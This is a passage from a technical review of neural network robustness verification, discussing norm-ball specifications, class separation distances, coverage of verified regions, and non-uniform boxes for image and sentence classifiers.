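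Later studies have added little direct evidence. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes showing a lecture audience two photographs altered by at most 8/255. The audience mostly mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the attacked model had, but they saw only those two images and chose from a short list of classes. In a survey reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether an image had been altered, not what it showed.

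Another recent human study concerns images outside the balls. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks, all trained to be robust at 4/255, agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The study shows that training a network to be constant near real photographs doesn't give it human class boundaries further away, though Reznik and colleagues note that this is not a failure of robustness within the balls.

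The benchmark is still in use. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack as valid only if a person would not misclassify the result, but its experiments report accuracy under AutoAttack, with Bartoldson and colleagues' network as the leading baseline.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

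The best-known reply comes from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. To find out whether robustness and accuracy necessarily conflict, they measured the L-infinity distance between each training image and the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset and half that distance, which is the largest radius at which balls around images with different labels cannot overlap.

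| Dataset | Customary radius | Smallest distance between labels | Half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three examples, including an image that appears twice with different labels. Restricted ImageNet needed a similar clean-up. Distances from test images to differently labelled training images were slightly larger in all four datasets.

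Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if differently labelled inputs are always at least 2r apart. The classifier gives every point the label of the nearest class. A real input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. Moving it by r leaves it at most r from its own class and at least r from any other, so its own class is still at least as close as any other.

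This answers the claim that no classifier could satisfy all the norm-ball specifications at once, but not the claim that satisfying them can mean giving wrong answers. On MNIST, any radius up to 0.369 passes the separation test, yet people saw a different digit in about a fifth to a quarter of the images altered at radius 0.3. The closest two training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, so even at radius 0.4 no ball around a training digit contains a training digit with another label. Hand-editing at radius 0.4 still changed the label of 88% of the digits tried.

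The distances are large because the L-infinity norm measures only the largest difference at any one pixel. MNIST strokes are nearly white on a nearly black background, so two digits whose strokes fail to line up at even one pixel can be almost 1 apart. But people can read a stroke at 0.4 of full brightness. The faint digits that cause this problem are not in the dataset, so measuring distances within the dataset cannot detect them. CIFAR-10 has the same problem on a smaller scale. Half the smallest distance is about 27/255, but the invalid images appeared at 8/255.

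Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the underlying distribution. They write that differently labelled images might be closer together than their figures suggest, but must be rare enough not to show up in test sets. This argument is reasonable if the aim is good performance in normal operation, where a wrong answer on an image that never occurs does no harm. It is weaker as a defence of the specification, which covers every point in the ball, and it does not cover the case where someone creates such an image on purpose. The argument is strongest for MNIST at radius 0.1, where neither human study tested for changed labels.

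In contrast to the sampled distances, *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) shows that, among all possible images of a large enough size, nearly all members of a suitable class are extremely close to some image outside it, compared with the typical distance between two random images. Most possible images are meaningless noise, so this result isn't much use for choosing a radius for photographs. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) accepts the separation finding but points out that an image can still be closer to one from another class than to one from its own, so distance isn't a good guide to class.

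### Radii that vary from point to point

If the distance to the nearest change of label varies between inputs, the radius should arguably vary too. Jacobsen and colleagues noticed that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others, and warned that one radius might not suit a whole dataset. Chowdhury and Urner's rule sets each input's radius to a fraction c of the distance to the nearest example with a different label.

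Chowdhury and Urner want a network's answer to stay the same around each input for as far as the most accurate possible classifier's does. Unlike a fixed radius, this requirement can never penalize that classifier. But nobody can check it without knowing the best classifier, which can't be computed, so the rule approximates it using distances between labelled examples.

They also add random points from each of the resulting balls to the training set, with the label of the ball's centre. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on this larger dataset still becomes as accurate as desired with enough examples, if c is one half and each input has only one correct label. The number of examples in their bound grows exponentially with the number of features, so it is far too large for images. The theorem also covers only accuracy on inputs that actually occur, so it does not show that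 every added point has the right label.

Yang and colleagues' measurements indicate that, with c at one half and distances in the L-infinity norm, the rule would give every MNIST training digit a radius of at least 0.369 and every CIFAR-10 training image a radius of at least 27/255. Both are larger than radii at which people have already seen labels change, so adapting the radius in this way would make the problem worse. A smaller c would help, but the data do not determine c any more than they determine ε. For the closest pair in CIFAR-10, a c of about 0.15 gives the customary 8/255. The rule is also sensitive to labelling errors, and would give a radius of zero to the SVHN image that appears twice with different labels.

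Muthukumar and colleagues make the limit depend on direction as well as position. They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. To score a change, they measure how far it goes in each unsafe direction, divide by the distance to the class boundary in that direction, and take the largest result. A change that goes straight towards another class gets a high score, while noise or blur of the same size can get a low one. They estimate the unsafe directions from training images with other labels, since nobody knows the true boundary.

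This suits the MNIST examples better than any choice of radius, because the automatic method made those images by moving a digit towards one from another class. It works only if the training set contains an image in roughly the right direction. Somebody also has to set a threshold for the score, which means deciding how far a picture of a 1 can move towards a 4 before it stops being a 1.

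## How many real inputs do verified balls contain?

If the radius is small enough that every image in the ball has the reference input's label, a proof shows that the network classifies them all correctly, but the network may never receive most of them. If the centre is the only real image in the ball, the proof covers one image that somebody had already labelled and a huge number of slightly altered copies. How often this happens depends on how large a radius can be verified and how far apart real inputs are.

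### Why a verified ball stops short of the next image

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that balls around training images can hardly ever cover a new image. Let x be a training image and z a new image of the same class.

1. A verifier can prove the ball around x only if the ball contains no adversarial example. The radius must therefore be smaller than the distance from x to the nearest one.
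2. The ball covers z only if the radius is at least the distance from x to z.
3. In real data, z is usually further from x than the nearest adversarial example is.

So z lies outside every ball that a verifier could prove around x. This holds however the verifier works, so a faster or more precise one would not help.

Their example uses a handwritten 1 from the MNIST test set and the training image closest to it. They found an altered copy of the training image, only 0.2 away from it, that the network classifies as an 8. Within that radius, the verifier Marabou found counterexamples for three wrong labels. The test image, an ordinary 1, is much further from the training image.

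The third step is an empirical claim, so they tested it by measuring the L-infinity distance between every pair of MNIST images with the same label. For each digit, even the smallest distance was well above 0.05, which they give as the largest radius in the 2021 verification contest. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, found the nearest neighbour of every MNIST test image. The closest pair was 0.33 apart, and most images were much further than that from their nearest neighbour.

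Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) later made a direct count. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, they report that balls of radius 0.2 cover none of the MNIST test images, whether or not a verifier could prove the balls. They describe 0.2 as the maximum radius in the contest, which seems to contradict the earlier figure of 0.05. But they cite *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), which also covers the 2020 and 2022 contests, so both figures could be right if one of those years used larger balls. The conclusion holds for either radius, because a ball of radius 0.05 lies inside the ball of radius 0.2 with the same centre.

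The argument's weak point is that the distance to the nearest adversarial example depends on the network, and training for robustness increases that distance. The MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues tested had a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. A ball of that size around a test image can contain another test image, but it can also contain images of other digits.

| L-infinity distance on MNIST | What happens at this distance |
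|---|---|
| 0.05 | Largest radius in the 2021 contest, according to Geng, Le and colleagues |
| 0.2 | Balls of this radius cover no test images |
| 0.3 | People see a different digit in about a fifth to a quarter of deliberately altered images |
| 0.33 | Distance between the two closest test images |
| 0.4 | People see a different digit in up to 88% of deliberately altered images |
| 0.737 | Distance between the two closest training images with different labels |

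On MNIST, no radius avoids both drawbacks of the norm ball. When the balls are large enough to contain a second real image, many also contain images for which the specification requires the wrong answer. Geng, Le and colleagues conclude that the region should have a different shape and propose defining it by the network's neuron activity.

### Volume and coverage

Another way to show how little a ball contains is to compute its volume. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, so the set of all possible images is a cube with sides of length 1 and a volume of 1. A ball of radius 0.05 has sides of length 0.1. Its volume is at most

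0.1^784 = 10^−784.

"At most" is needed because part of the ball can lie outside the cube. A black pixel can only get brighter and a white one can only get darker. For a purely black and white digit, the part of the ball inside the cube therefore has sides of 0.05 and a volume of about 10^−1020. Balls around all 60,000 training images would together fill less than 10^−779 of the cube.

Very little follows from these numbers, because almost every point in the cube is an image of random noise, and nobody needs a digit classifier to handle noise. The relevant measure is the share of real digits that a region contains, which can be very different from its share of the volume. For example, images whose top left pixel is brighter than 0.5 fill half the cube but include practically no MNIST digits, because the corners of MNIST images are black. Nearly all MNIST digits lie in the region where all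 108 border pixels are darker than 0.05, which fills less than 10^−140 of the cube.

Volume is also very sensitive to the radius in high dimensions. Increasing the radius from 0.050 to 0.051 multiplies the volume of a 784-dimensional ball by more than five million, but may not add a single new digit. Geng, Le and colleagues point out that a tenfold increase in radius on CIFAR-10 enlarges the region by a factor of 10^3072. This is correct, but it doesn't measure how many more photographs the region contains.

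Coverage, the fraction of held-out real inputs that fall inside the verified regions, is a better measure. The inputs must have played no part in choosing the regions, because every reference input lies in its own ball and counting the centres would always give 100%. If none of 10,000 held-out test images falls inside the balls, then with 95% confidence the balls cover less than about 0.03% of future images from the same source.

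Coverage is only as representative as the held-out data, and it gives a rare, dangerous input the same weight as any other. It also doesn't measure correctness, since a region containing every possible image has perfect coverage. It is useful only alongside a proof about the region and some reason to believe the required label is right.

### How many balls would it take?

More training data would put the centres closer together, so in principle enough balls could cover every real input. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, work out how many that would take. They assume that the data manifold, the set of real inputs, is a surface whose number of dimensions, k, is far smaller than the number of features, d. For handwritten digits, the k dimensions might include slant, stroke thickness, size and position.

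Their simplest case is a flat manifold with sides of length L. They place centres on a regular grid with spacing Δ. The points furthest from any centre are the middles of the grid cells, at a Euclidean distance of √k·Δ/2. Balls of radius δ therefore cover the manifold when Δ = 2δ/√k, which takes

(√k·L / 2δ)^k balls.

The number of features does not appear in this formula, but the number of balls grows exponentially with k. The formula is for Euclidean balls. The corresponding count for L-infinity balls is (L/2ε)^k if the manifold runs parallel to the axes. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, this means 10 balls for a line, 100 for a flat sheet and ten billion for a ten-dimensional manifold. Handwriting surely varies in more than four ways, but the 60,000 training images of MNIST would be enough for at most four dimensions, and only if they lay exactly on the grid.

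The same reasoning explains why balls can do reasonably well on problems with few inputs. Geng, Wang and colleagues plot in two dimensions the situations in which the aircraft system ACAS Xu should advise a weak left turn. Verified balls around three reference points cover 4.23% of that region. At that rate, about 70 balls would together equal the region's area, but covering it would take more because its outline is irregular.

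Covering the manifold is enough for normal operation, but if an attacker can alter any real input by up to ε, the balls must cover every point within ε of the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call this set a tubular neighbourhood. If a verifier has proved a ball of radius r around x, and a real input z is at distance δ < r from x, then the ball also contains every point within r − δ of z, so the network is proved robust to changes to z of up to that size. On MNIST, the test images are too far from the centres of the balls to get any such guarantee.

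Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that Euclidean balls that only just cover a manifold leave nearly all of its tube uncovered when d is much larger than k. Most of the tube's volume is near its outer surface, and the balls are very narrow there. For a flat manifold in 784 dimensions, their formula gives these upper limits on the share of the tube that the grid of balls can fill:

| Dimensions of the manifold | Largest possible share of the tube |
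|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 10 | about 3 billionths |

This second result does not carry over directly to L-infinity balls. If the manifold is flat and parallel to the axes, cubes that tile it also fill its tube, apart from the edges. Real data will not be aligned this neatly, but the table still does not measure cubes around images. The result also concerns volume, so it has the weaknesses described above. The exponential growth in the number of balls matters more for verification, and it holds for cubes too.

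A follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), repeats the conclusion that balls around training sets of realistic size cover almost none of the tube. It replaces each ball with a Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to one training example than to any other. These cells leave no gaps, but they guarantee correct classification only if the nearest training example always has the right label and the network outputs that label throughout the cell.

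### Which radii verifiers can prove now

Verifiers can verify only very small balls for networks trained only for accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, stopping each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, for up to five minutes per ball. On average, it verified 81.6% of the balls at radius 0.006, 54.3% at 0.007 and 22.3% at 0.008. These radii are at most about two of the 255 brightness steps, and roughly a fortieth of the distance between the two closest test images.

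Networks with almost identical accuracies varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points at radius 0.007. Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that sorted photographs of the surface of Mars by whether they showed frost. The share of proved balls fell from 77.3% at radius 0.0003 to 39.1% at 0.0009. Radii in this range are smaller than one brightness step, so if the pixels take only whole brightness values, each ball contains only the image at its centre.

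Certified training produces larger verified balls. It penalizes the network when the computed bounds on its scores are too loose to prove that every point in a ball gets the right label. The six networks in the 1,000-second trial described earlier were trained this way, and Ladner and colleagues give the results for each. TinyImageNet contains photographs from 200 classes.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
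|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ladner and colleagues describe these networks as state of the art for certified robustness. Going from a radius of 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 lowers standard accuracy by more than 26 percentage points, and robustness is still proved for only about a third of the test images. Because of timeouts, it is also unclear whether the narrow or the wide network is more robust at 2/255. The narrow network's verified accuracy is almost six points higher, but if every undecided ball turned out to be robust, the true figure would be 74.61%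 for the wide network and 72.62% for the narrow one.

The coverage measurements above are for MNIST, and results for photographs could differ. The distance of 0.212 (about 54/255) that Yang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 applies only to pairs with different labels, so two images of the same class could be closer. But a second photograph falls inside a ball of radius 8/255 around the first only if each of its 3,072 values is within 8/255 of the corresponding value in the first. Near-duplicates might be that close, but photographs of two different dogs almost certainly would not be.

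Certified accuracy is still a useful estimate for future inputs. If new photographs come from the same source as the test set, the first network in the table should classify about 66% of them correctly, with a provably stable ball around each. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about one percentage point. This is the same kind of evidence as ordinary test accuracy, and it doesn't identify which new photographs belong to the 66%. As Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note, proofs for one set of balls do not guarantee robustness in balls that nobody has checked.

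Le and Cao's results suggest some caution with small test sets. They split their 100 inputs in half and checked whether the networks with the most proofs on one half also had the most on the other. The correlation was at least 96.6% on MNIST but as low as 31.1% on the Mars photographs. Noise may partly explain the low Mars correlation, because with 50 inputs the sampling error is around 7 percentage points, similar to the real differences between the Mars networks.

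### Verifying each input as it arrives

The coverage problem arises only if balls around old images have to cover new ones. A system can instead run the network on each new input as it arrives, draw a ball around that input, and use a verifier to check whether the answer is the same throughout the ball. Every input is then at the centre of its own ball. This is the best defence of the norm ball, and it gives the user a real guarantee.

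Suppose an attacker changes each pixel of a genuine image x by at most ε to produce z, and the system sees only z. Distance is symmetric, so x lies in the ball of radius ε around z. If a verifier proves that the network gives the same answer throughout that ball, the user knows, without seeing x, that the attack did not change the network's answer. The same holds for sensor noise of up to ε per pixel.

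The new input has no label, so the verifier can check only whether the network's prediction stays the same throughout the ball. A proof of robustness therefore doesn't show that the prediction is correct.

The first network in the table classifies 83.54% of the test images correctly and 16.46% incorrectly. The check would accept the 66.04% that are both correct and provably stable, plus any wrong answers that are also provably stable. If all the wrong answers were provably stable, they would make up 20% of the accepted answers. The real share is probably lower, but certified accuracy doesn't measure it because it counts only correct answers. The check would also reject or time out on 17.5% of all images even though the network classifies them correctly. The system would need another way to handle these, such as asking a person.

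Verification can also take too long. A few minutes might be acceptable for a medical scan but not for steering a car, where a camera that takes ten pictures a second leaves a tenth of a second for each one. The trial above allowed 1,000 seconds and still left some balls undecided. In the contest entry for another benchmark, the developers of the verifier CORA note that a single instance can take several days. Waiting longer often doesn't help much. Le and Cao chose a limit of five minutes because α,β-CROWN had solved the vast majority of its 2025 contest instances by then and solved few more afterwards.

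An incomplete verifier is faster but proves less. The 2026 contest included 60 balls from the six networks in the table, with a time limit averaging six minutes per ball. α,β-CROWN verified 27 and found counterexamples in 11, leaving 22 unsolved. SuperSimple, which doesn't split the problem into cases, found counterexamples in the same number but verified none. The organisers chose many hard balls, so typical inputs would give better results.

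Some of the verification can be done in advance. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen describe a method called shared certificates, which Fischer and colleagues proposed in 2022. It first verifies the balls around several thousand training images and records the ranges of neuron values partway through the network. It then enlarges these ranges into templates and proves that everything inside a template leads to the right label. For a new input, the verifier computes these ranges for its ball layer by layer and stops as soon as they fit inside a template. Images with very different pixels can share a template because the network may process them similarly. But preparing the templates takes hours, and the method works only with incomplete verifiers.

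### Verifying many balls together

If all the inputs are available beforehand, as in a test set, a verifier can also save time by handling similar balls together. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built a complete verifier, BaVerLy, to do this. Their first idea was to verify a single region around several similar images. This failed for most balls because the images are so far apart that the region includes much more than the balls.

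BaVerLy therefore combines the balls later, inside the network. It analyses each ball separately up to a certain layer, then checks from there whether any of the resulting ranges can lead to a wrong label. If none can, it has verified the whole group. If it finds a possible counterexample, it identifies the ball it came from, verifies that ball separately from the first layer, and continues with the others. The separate check is necessary because the ranges are approximate, so the counterexample may not correspond to any real point in the ball.

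The choice of groups matters because a neuron that is on for one image and off for another is always undecided for the pair, which adds cases to check. BaVerLy groups images for which mostly the same neurons are on, and learns during the run which group size lets it verify the most balls per second. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the balls one at a time, and 4.1 times as fast in the best case. It cut the average total time from 13 hours to 5.

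BaVerLy makes certified accuracy faster to measure, but it does not improve coverage, because it proves nothing about images outside the balls it is given. A fourfold speed-up is also small compared with the number of balls needed to cover a data manifold, which doubles with each extra dimension even if the balls are half as wide as the manifold.

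## Can the box be reshaped to fit the network or the data?

A verified ball can grow only until it reaches the nearest adversarial example. If the network is very sensitive to one feature and barely responds to another, the sensitive feature limits the range of both. Researchers have therefore tried giving each feature its own range around the same reference input, which turns the cube into a box with unequal sides. Most verifiers can handle such boxes without modification because they already track a separate range for each feature. Chowdhury and Urner instead let the radius vary from input to input, but each region is still a ball.

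### The largest safe box for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two labels, a short calculation gives the best box. Let the margin m be the amount by which the correct score exceeds the other score at the reference input. Let w_i be the amount by which this difference changes when feature i rises by 1. If feature i can move by up to ε_i in either direction, it can lower the difference by at most |w_i|ε_i. All the features can do this at once, so the box is safe if

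|w₁|ε₁ + |w₂|ε₂ + … + |w_d|ε_d ≤ m.

At equality, one corner of the box lies on the decision boundary, where the two scores tie. The largest uniform ball has radius m divided by the sum of the |w_i|.

To find the box with the largest volume, think of |w_i|ε_i as feature i's share of the margin. The volume is proportional to the product of these shares. A product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal, so each feature should get m/d, which gives

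ε_i = m / (d|w_i|).

Here are the results for w = (10, 1) and m = 1.1. The last row maximises the average width instead of the area.

| Box | ε₁ | ε₂ | Area | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform ball | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Largest area | 0.055 | 0.55 | 0.121 | 0.605 |
| Largest average width | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The box with the largest area has three times the ball's area but does not contain the ball. For example, a change of 0.08 in the first feature alone is inside the ball but outside the box. Maximising the average width instead uses the whole margin on the less sensitive feature and allows no change in the other. If a feature has a weight of zero, its range can be unlimited under either objective.

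Volume again exaggerates the gain when there are many features. With 784 features, half with weight 10 and half with weight 1, the geometric mean of the fitted ranges is 1.74 times the uniform radius, but the fitted box has about 10^188 times the volume of the uniform one.

### Searching for the largest box in a deep network

No such formula exists for a deep network, because a feature's effect on the scores depends on which neurons are on, and this can change within the box. Binary search can find the largest uniform ball because the only unknown is its radius. A box for an MNIST image with separate lower and upper limits for each pixel has 1,568 unknowns, so a search program needs a way to choose which limits to move.

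*On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) maximises the product of the ε_i while keeping the lowest possible score for the correct label above the highest possible score for every other label. An incomplete verifier computes differentiable bounds on these scores, and the method uses their gradients to adjust all the ε_i together, with a penalty for violating the condition. If the final box is slightly too large to verify, the method shrinks it by 1% at a time until the proof succeeds.

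Liu and colleagues compared the geometric average of the fitted ranges with the largest uniform radius that the same verifier could prove. For ordinary MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, the fitted ranges were only 5% to 18% larger. For robust networks, which were trained on attacked images, they were 1.5 to 2.8 times as large. On SVHN, they were 3.3 times as large for the ordinary network and 5.2 times as large for the robust one. They infer that robust networks rely on fewer features, which leaves more room to widen the ranges of the others.

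A loose verifier can stop a box from growing long before the network makes a mistake. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, therefore built a system, MaRVeL, around a more precise one. It looks for a maximal box, meaning one in which widening any range would let in an adversarial example. Among maximal boxes, it aims for the one with the largest average width. The search works as follows:

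1. Start with a box that contains only the reference input.
2. Use a fast incomplete verifier to rule out labels that cannot win anywhere in the box. For each remaining label, use the precise verifier to find the "weakest points", where the correct label's lead over it is smallest.
3. If the correct label wins everywhere, save the box. Then move all the limits a small step, in a direction that increases both the size of the box and the correct label's lead at the weakest points.
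4. If the box contains an adversarial example, return to the last saved box and freeze the limits whose latest move let the example in.
5. Stop when every limit is frozen or has reached the end of its feature's possible range, or when further steps achieve too little. Return the last saved box.

In their two-dimensional example, both features run from −1 to 1 and the reference input is (0.075, 0.93). The second feature's upper limit soon stops at 1. At step 89, the box includes an adversarial example at its lower right corner, and MaRVeL freezes the two limits that meet there. A step later, an adversarial example at the lower left freezes the last limit. The final box runs from 0.065 to 0.878 in the first feature and from 0.649 to 1 in the second, so the first feature can rise by 0.8 but fall by only 0.01. The best possible box, found by exhaustive grid search, is only 7% wider on average.

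Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen prove that a version of the algorithm returns a maximal box if the steps are small, the verifier is exact and the search ends with every limit frozen. The version they tested freezes more limits than necessary and stops the verifier after a set time, so its boxes may not be maximal, but the verifier has still proved each one safe.

MaRVeL's boxes were on average 5.1 times as wide as those of earlier methods, but much of this gain comes from the better verifier. The table separates the two effects for networks with two hidden layers. Each figure is an average over 50 inputs.

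| Dataset and neurons per layer | Ball, incomplete verifier | Ball, MaRVeL's verifier | MaRVeL's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 50 | 0.024 | 0.073 | 0.196 |
| MNIST, 100 | 0.020 | 0.068 | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 50 | 0.024 | 0.066 | 0.191 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 250 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, 400 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.047 |

For the smaller MNIST network, the better verifier triples the width of the ball, and reshaping then multiplies the average width by 2.7. For the larger Fashion-MNIST network, reshaping increases the average width by only about a third. Because MaRVeL maximises the average width, a box can be wider than the ball on average and still be narrower at some pixels. In the linear example, maximising the average width fixed the more sensitive feature at its original value.

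The search took 34 minutes per input on average, with a limit of one hour. At that rate, a single machine would need about eight months to process the 10,000 MNIST test images one at a time.

*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) requires the new region to contain the best uniform ball, so no part of that ball is lost. In the linear example, this would rule out any gain, because the ball already uses the whole margin. ANCER uses randomized smoothing, which averages the network's outputs over many noisy copies of an input. The average changes slowly as the input moves, which guarantees a stable answer nearby, though only with high probability because the method estimates the average from samples. Noise of equal strength in every feature gives a ball. ANCER adjusts the strength for each feature to maximise the region's volume, which gives an ellipsoid or a stretched diamond instead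 of a box.

Smoothing works on much larger networks than MaRVeL can handle. On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet photographs, the average equivalent radius of the certified region rose from 1.234 for the best uniform noise to 1.981 for the ellipsoid. However, fitting the noise to each input in effect creates a different classifier for each one, and two overlapping regions could have different answers. The system must therefore store every region it has certified. In the experiments, it gave no answer when two regions overlapped.

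A more recent, related method allows each feature either to move by a fixed ε or not to move at all. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) go through the features one at a time, freeing a feature if a verifier can prove that the answer stays the same when it and all the previously freed features vary together. In the linear example with ε = 0.5, this would free the second feature and fix the first. The method works on a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs, far more than the networks in the MaRVeL experiments, but its purpose is to explain the network's answer by finding the features it depends on, which are the ones that must stay fixed.

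### Does a larger box describe the task or the network?

A specification is useful because a network can fail it. If a program enlarges a box until just before the network's answer changes, the network passes by construction. The box then shows which input changes the network tolerates, but not which ones it should tolerate.

A flaw in the network can even make the box larger. Suppose a network has to tell a 1 from a 7 but ignores the pixels where a 7 has its horizontal stroke. A maximal box lets those pixels take any value, so the proof guarantees that the network will still answer "1" after someone draws the stroke that turns the digit into a 7. A network that used the stroke correctly would get a smaller box.

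Liu and colleagues made measurements that support this objection. They compared the lists of ranges for every pair of MNIST test images using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. The average was 0.977 for an ordinary network and 0.996 for a robust one, compared with about 0.75 for random lists of positive numbers. The boxes therefore had almost the same shape whatever digit the image showed. For a linear classifier the shapes are identical, because the formula for ε_i contains the weights and the margin but not the image. But which changes to a handwritten digit are harmless depends heavily on the digit and where its strokes are.

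The box's shape can still match the task. When Liu and colleagues trained a robust network to tell 1s from 7s, the narrow ranges were near the top of the image, where the horizontal stroke of a 7 would be. Looking at the shape is a useful way to find out what a network has learned, but a person had to recognise that the pattern made sense. Regions defined by a network's own neuron activity are circular in the same way.

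Larger boxes also do not necessarily contain more real inputs. In the widest MNIST boxes above, an average pixel can change by about 0.1 in either direction, while even the two closest test images differ by 0.33 at some pixel. A box could still contain a second image if its ranges were widest at the pixels where the two images differ most, but none of these measurements shows how often that happens.

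### Ranges fixed in advance

The objection does not apply if somebody chooses the ranges without looking at the network. The simplest way is to use knowledge of the task. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) studies detectors for malware, bad credit risks and spam accounts, where a uniform ball makes little sense. For example, an attacker who wants a malicious program to keep working cannot change all its features. The attacks considered in the paper add bytes to a Windows file without affecting what it does, which alters only three of the groups of features the detector receives. An expert who knows this can set the ranges of the features in the other groups to zero.

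The data can also supply the ranges. An applicant's age and number of dependents tend to be related, so changing both together may be more realistic than changing just one. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring a change relative to the features' spread and correlations in the data. A limit on this distance gives a tilted ellipsoid that is longest in the directions where real examples vary most.

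Erdemir and colleagues also try setting each range according to the feature's importance. One version measures importance by the feature's correlation with the label in the training data. Another uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's output, so the objection still partly applies. The intuition behind both is that more important features should have larger ranges, whereas the linear formula gives a feature a smaller range the more it affects the score.

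In tests on 1,000 spam accounts with an incomplete verifier, the share of accounts with a proof rose for one network from 34.72% with uniform regions to 80.2% with Mahalanobis regions. The network was no more robust, because only the regions had changed. The higher figure is an improvement only if the Mahalanobis regions better describe what spammers do.

A separate experiment gives some evidence that such regions are more realistic. Erdemir and colleagues trained detectors for malicious PDF files against changes from each type of region, then tested them with EvadeML, an attack that edits actual files. The detector trained on uniform changes caught 87.4% of the altered files, and the one trained on Mahalanobis changes 92.9%. This is better evidence than the share of successful proofs because the attack did not use either region. It doesn't show that every point in the region has the right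 label, since correlations describe how common a change is, not whether it is harmless.

### Boxes around reworded sentences

The coverage problem is worse for language. A network that classifies sentences usually receives an embedding, a list of numbers that another network computes from the sentence. Most such lists do not correspond to any sentence, so a small ball around one sentence's embedding may not contain the embedding of any other sentence.

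Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, build each box from a sentence and its variants. One of their tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, which matters because proposed laws would require chatbots to answer truthfully. Starting with "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", a program makes six variants by, for example, deleting a word, repeating one or changing the tense. The researchers embed all seven sentences and use the lowest and highest values in each dimension as the limits of the box. They also use language models to produce freer rewordings.

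An upright box fits badly when the points lie along a diagonal. If points are scattered within 0.05 of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), an upright box around them has an area of about 1, while a tilted box can have an area of only about 0.14. Casadio and colleagues therefore rotate the embedding space first, so that its axes follow the directions in which the sentences vary most. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points, would fit even better, but it is infeasible to compute in so many dimensions.

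They judge the regions by two measures. Verifiability is the share of regions that a verifier can prove, and generalisability is the share of a target set of sentences whose embeddings fall inside the verified regions. With ordinary cubes, improving one made the other worse, because small cubes were easy to prove but contained few sentences. The boxes around reworded sentences did better than cubes on both measures. Comparing volumes showed that the improvement came partly from size and partly from shape. Training the classifier against the worst points in these boxes made more of them provable than training against the worst points in ordinary balls.

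Generalisability resembles the coverage measure used for images, but the target set consists mostly of rewordings made by a program. A high score means that the boxes contain the kinds of rewording the program can produce, which may differ from how users phrase the question.

The correct label can also change inside the box. When Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" This no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the new sentence's embedding lies in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it. Casadio and colleagues count such cases as embedding errors and recommend reporting them with the other two measures. These errors are harder to find than their equivalents in images, because nobody can turn an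 arbitrary point in the box back into a sentence and read it.

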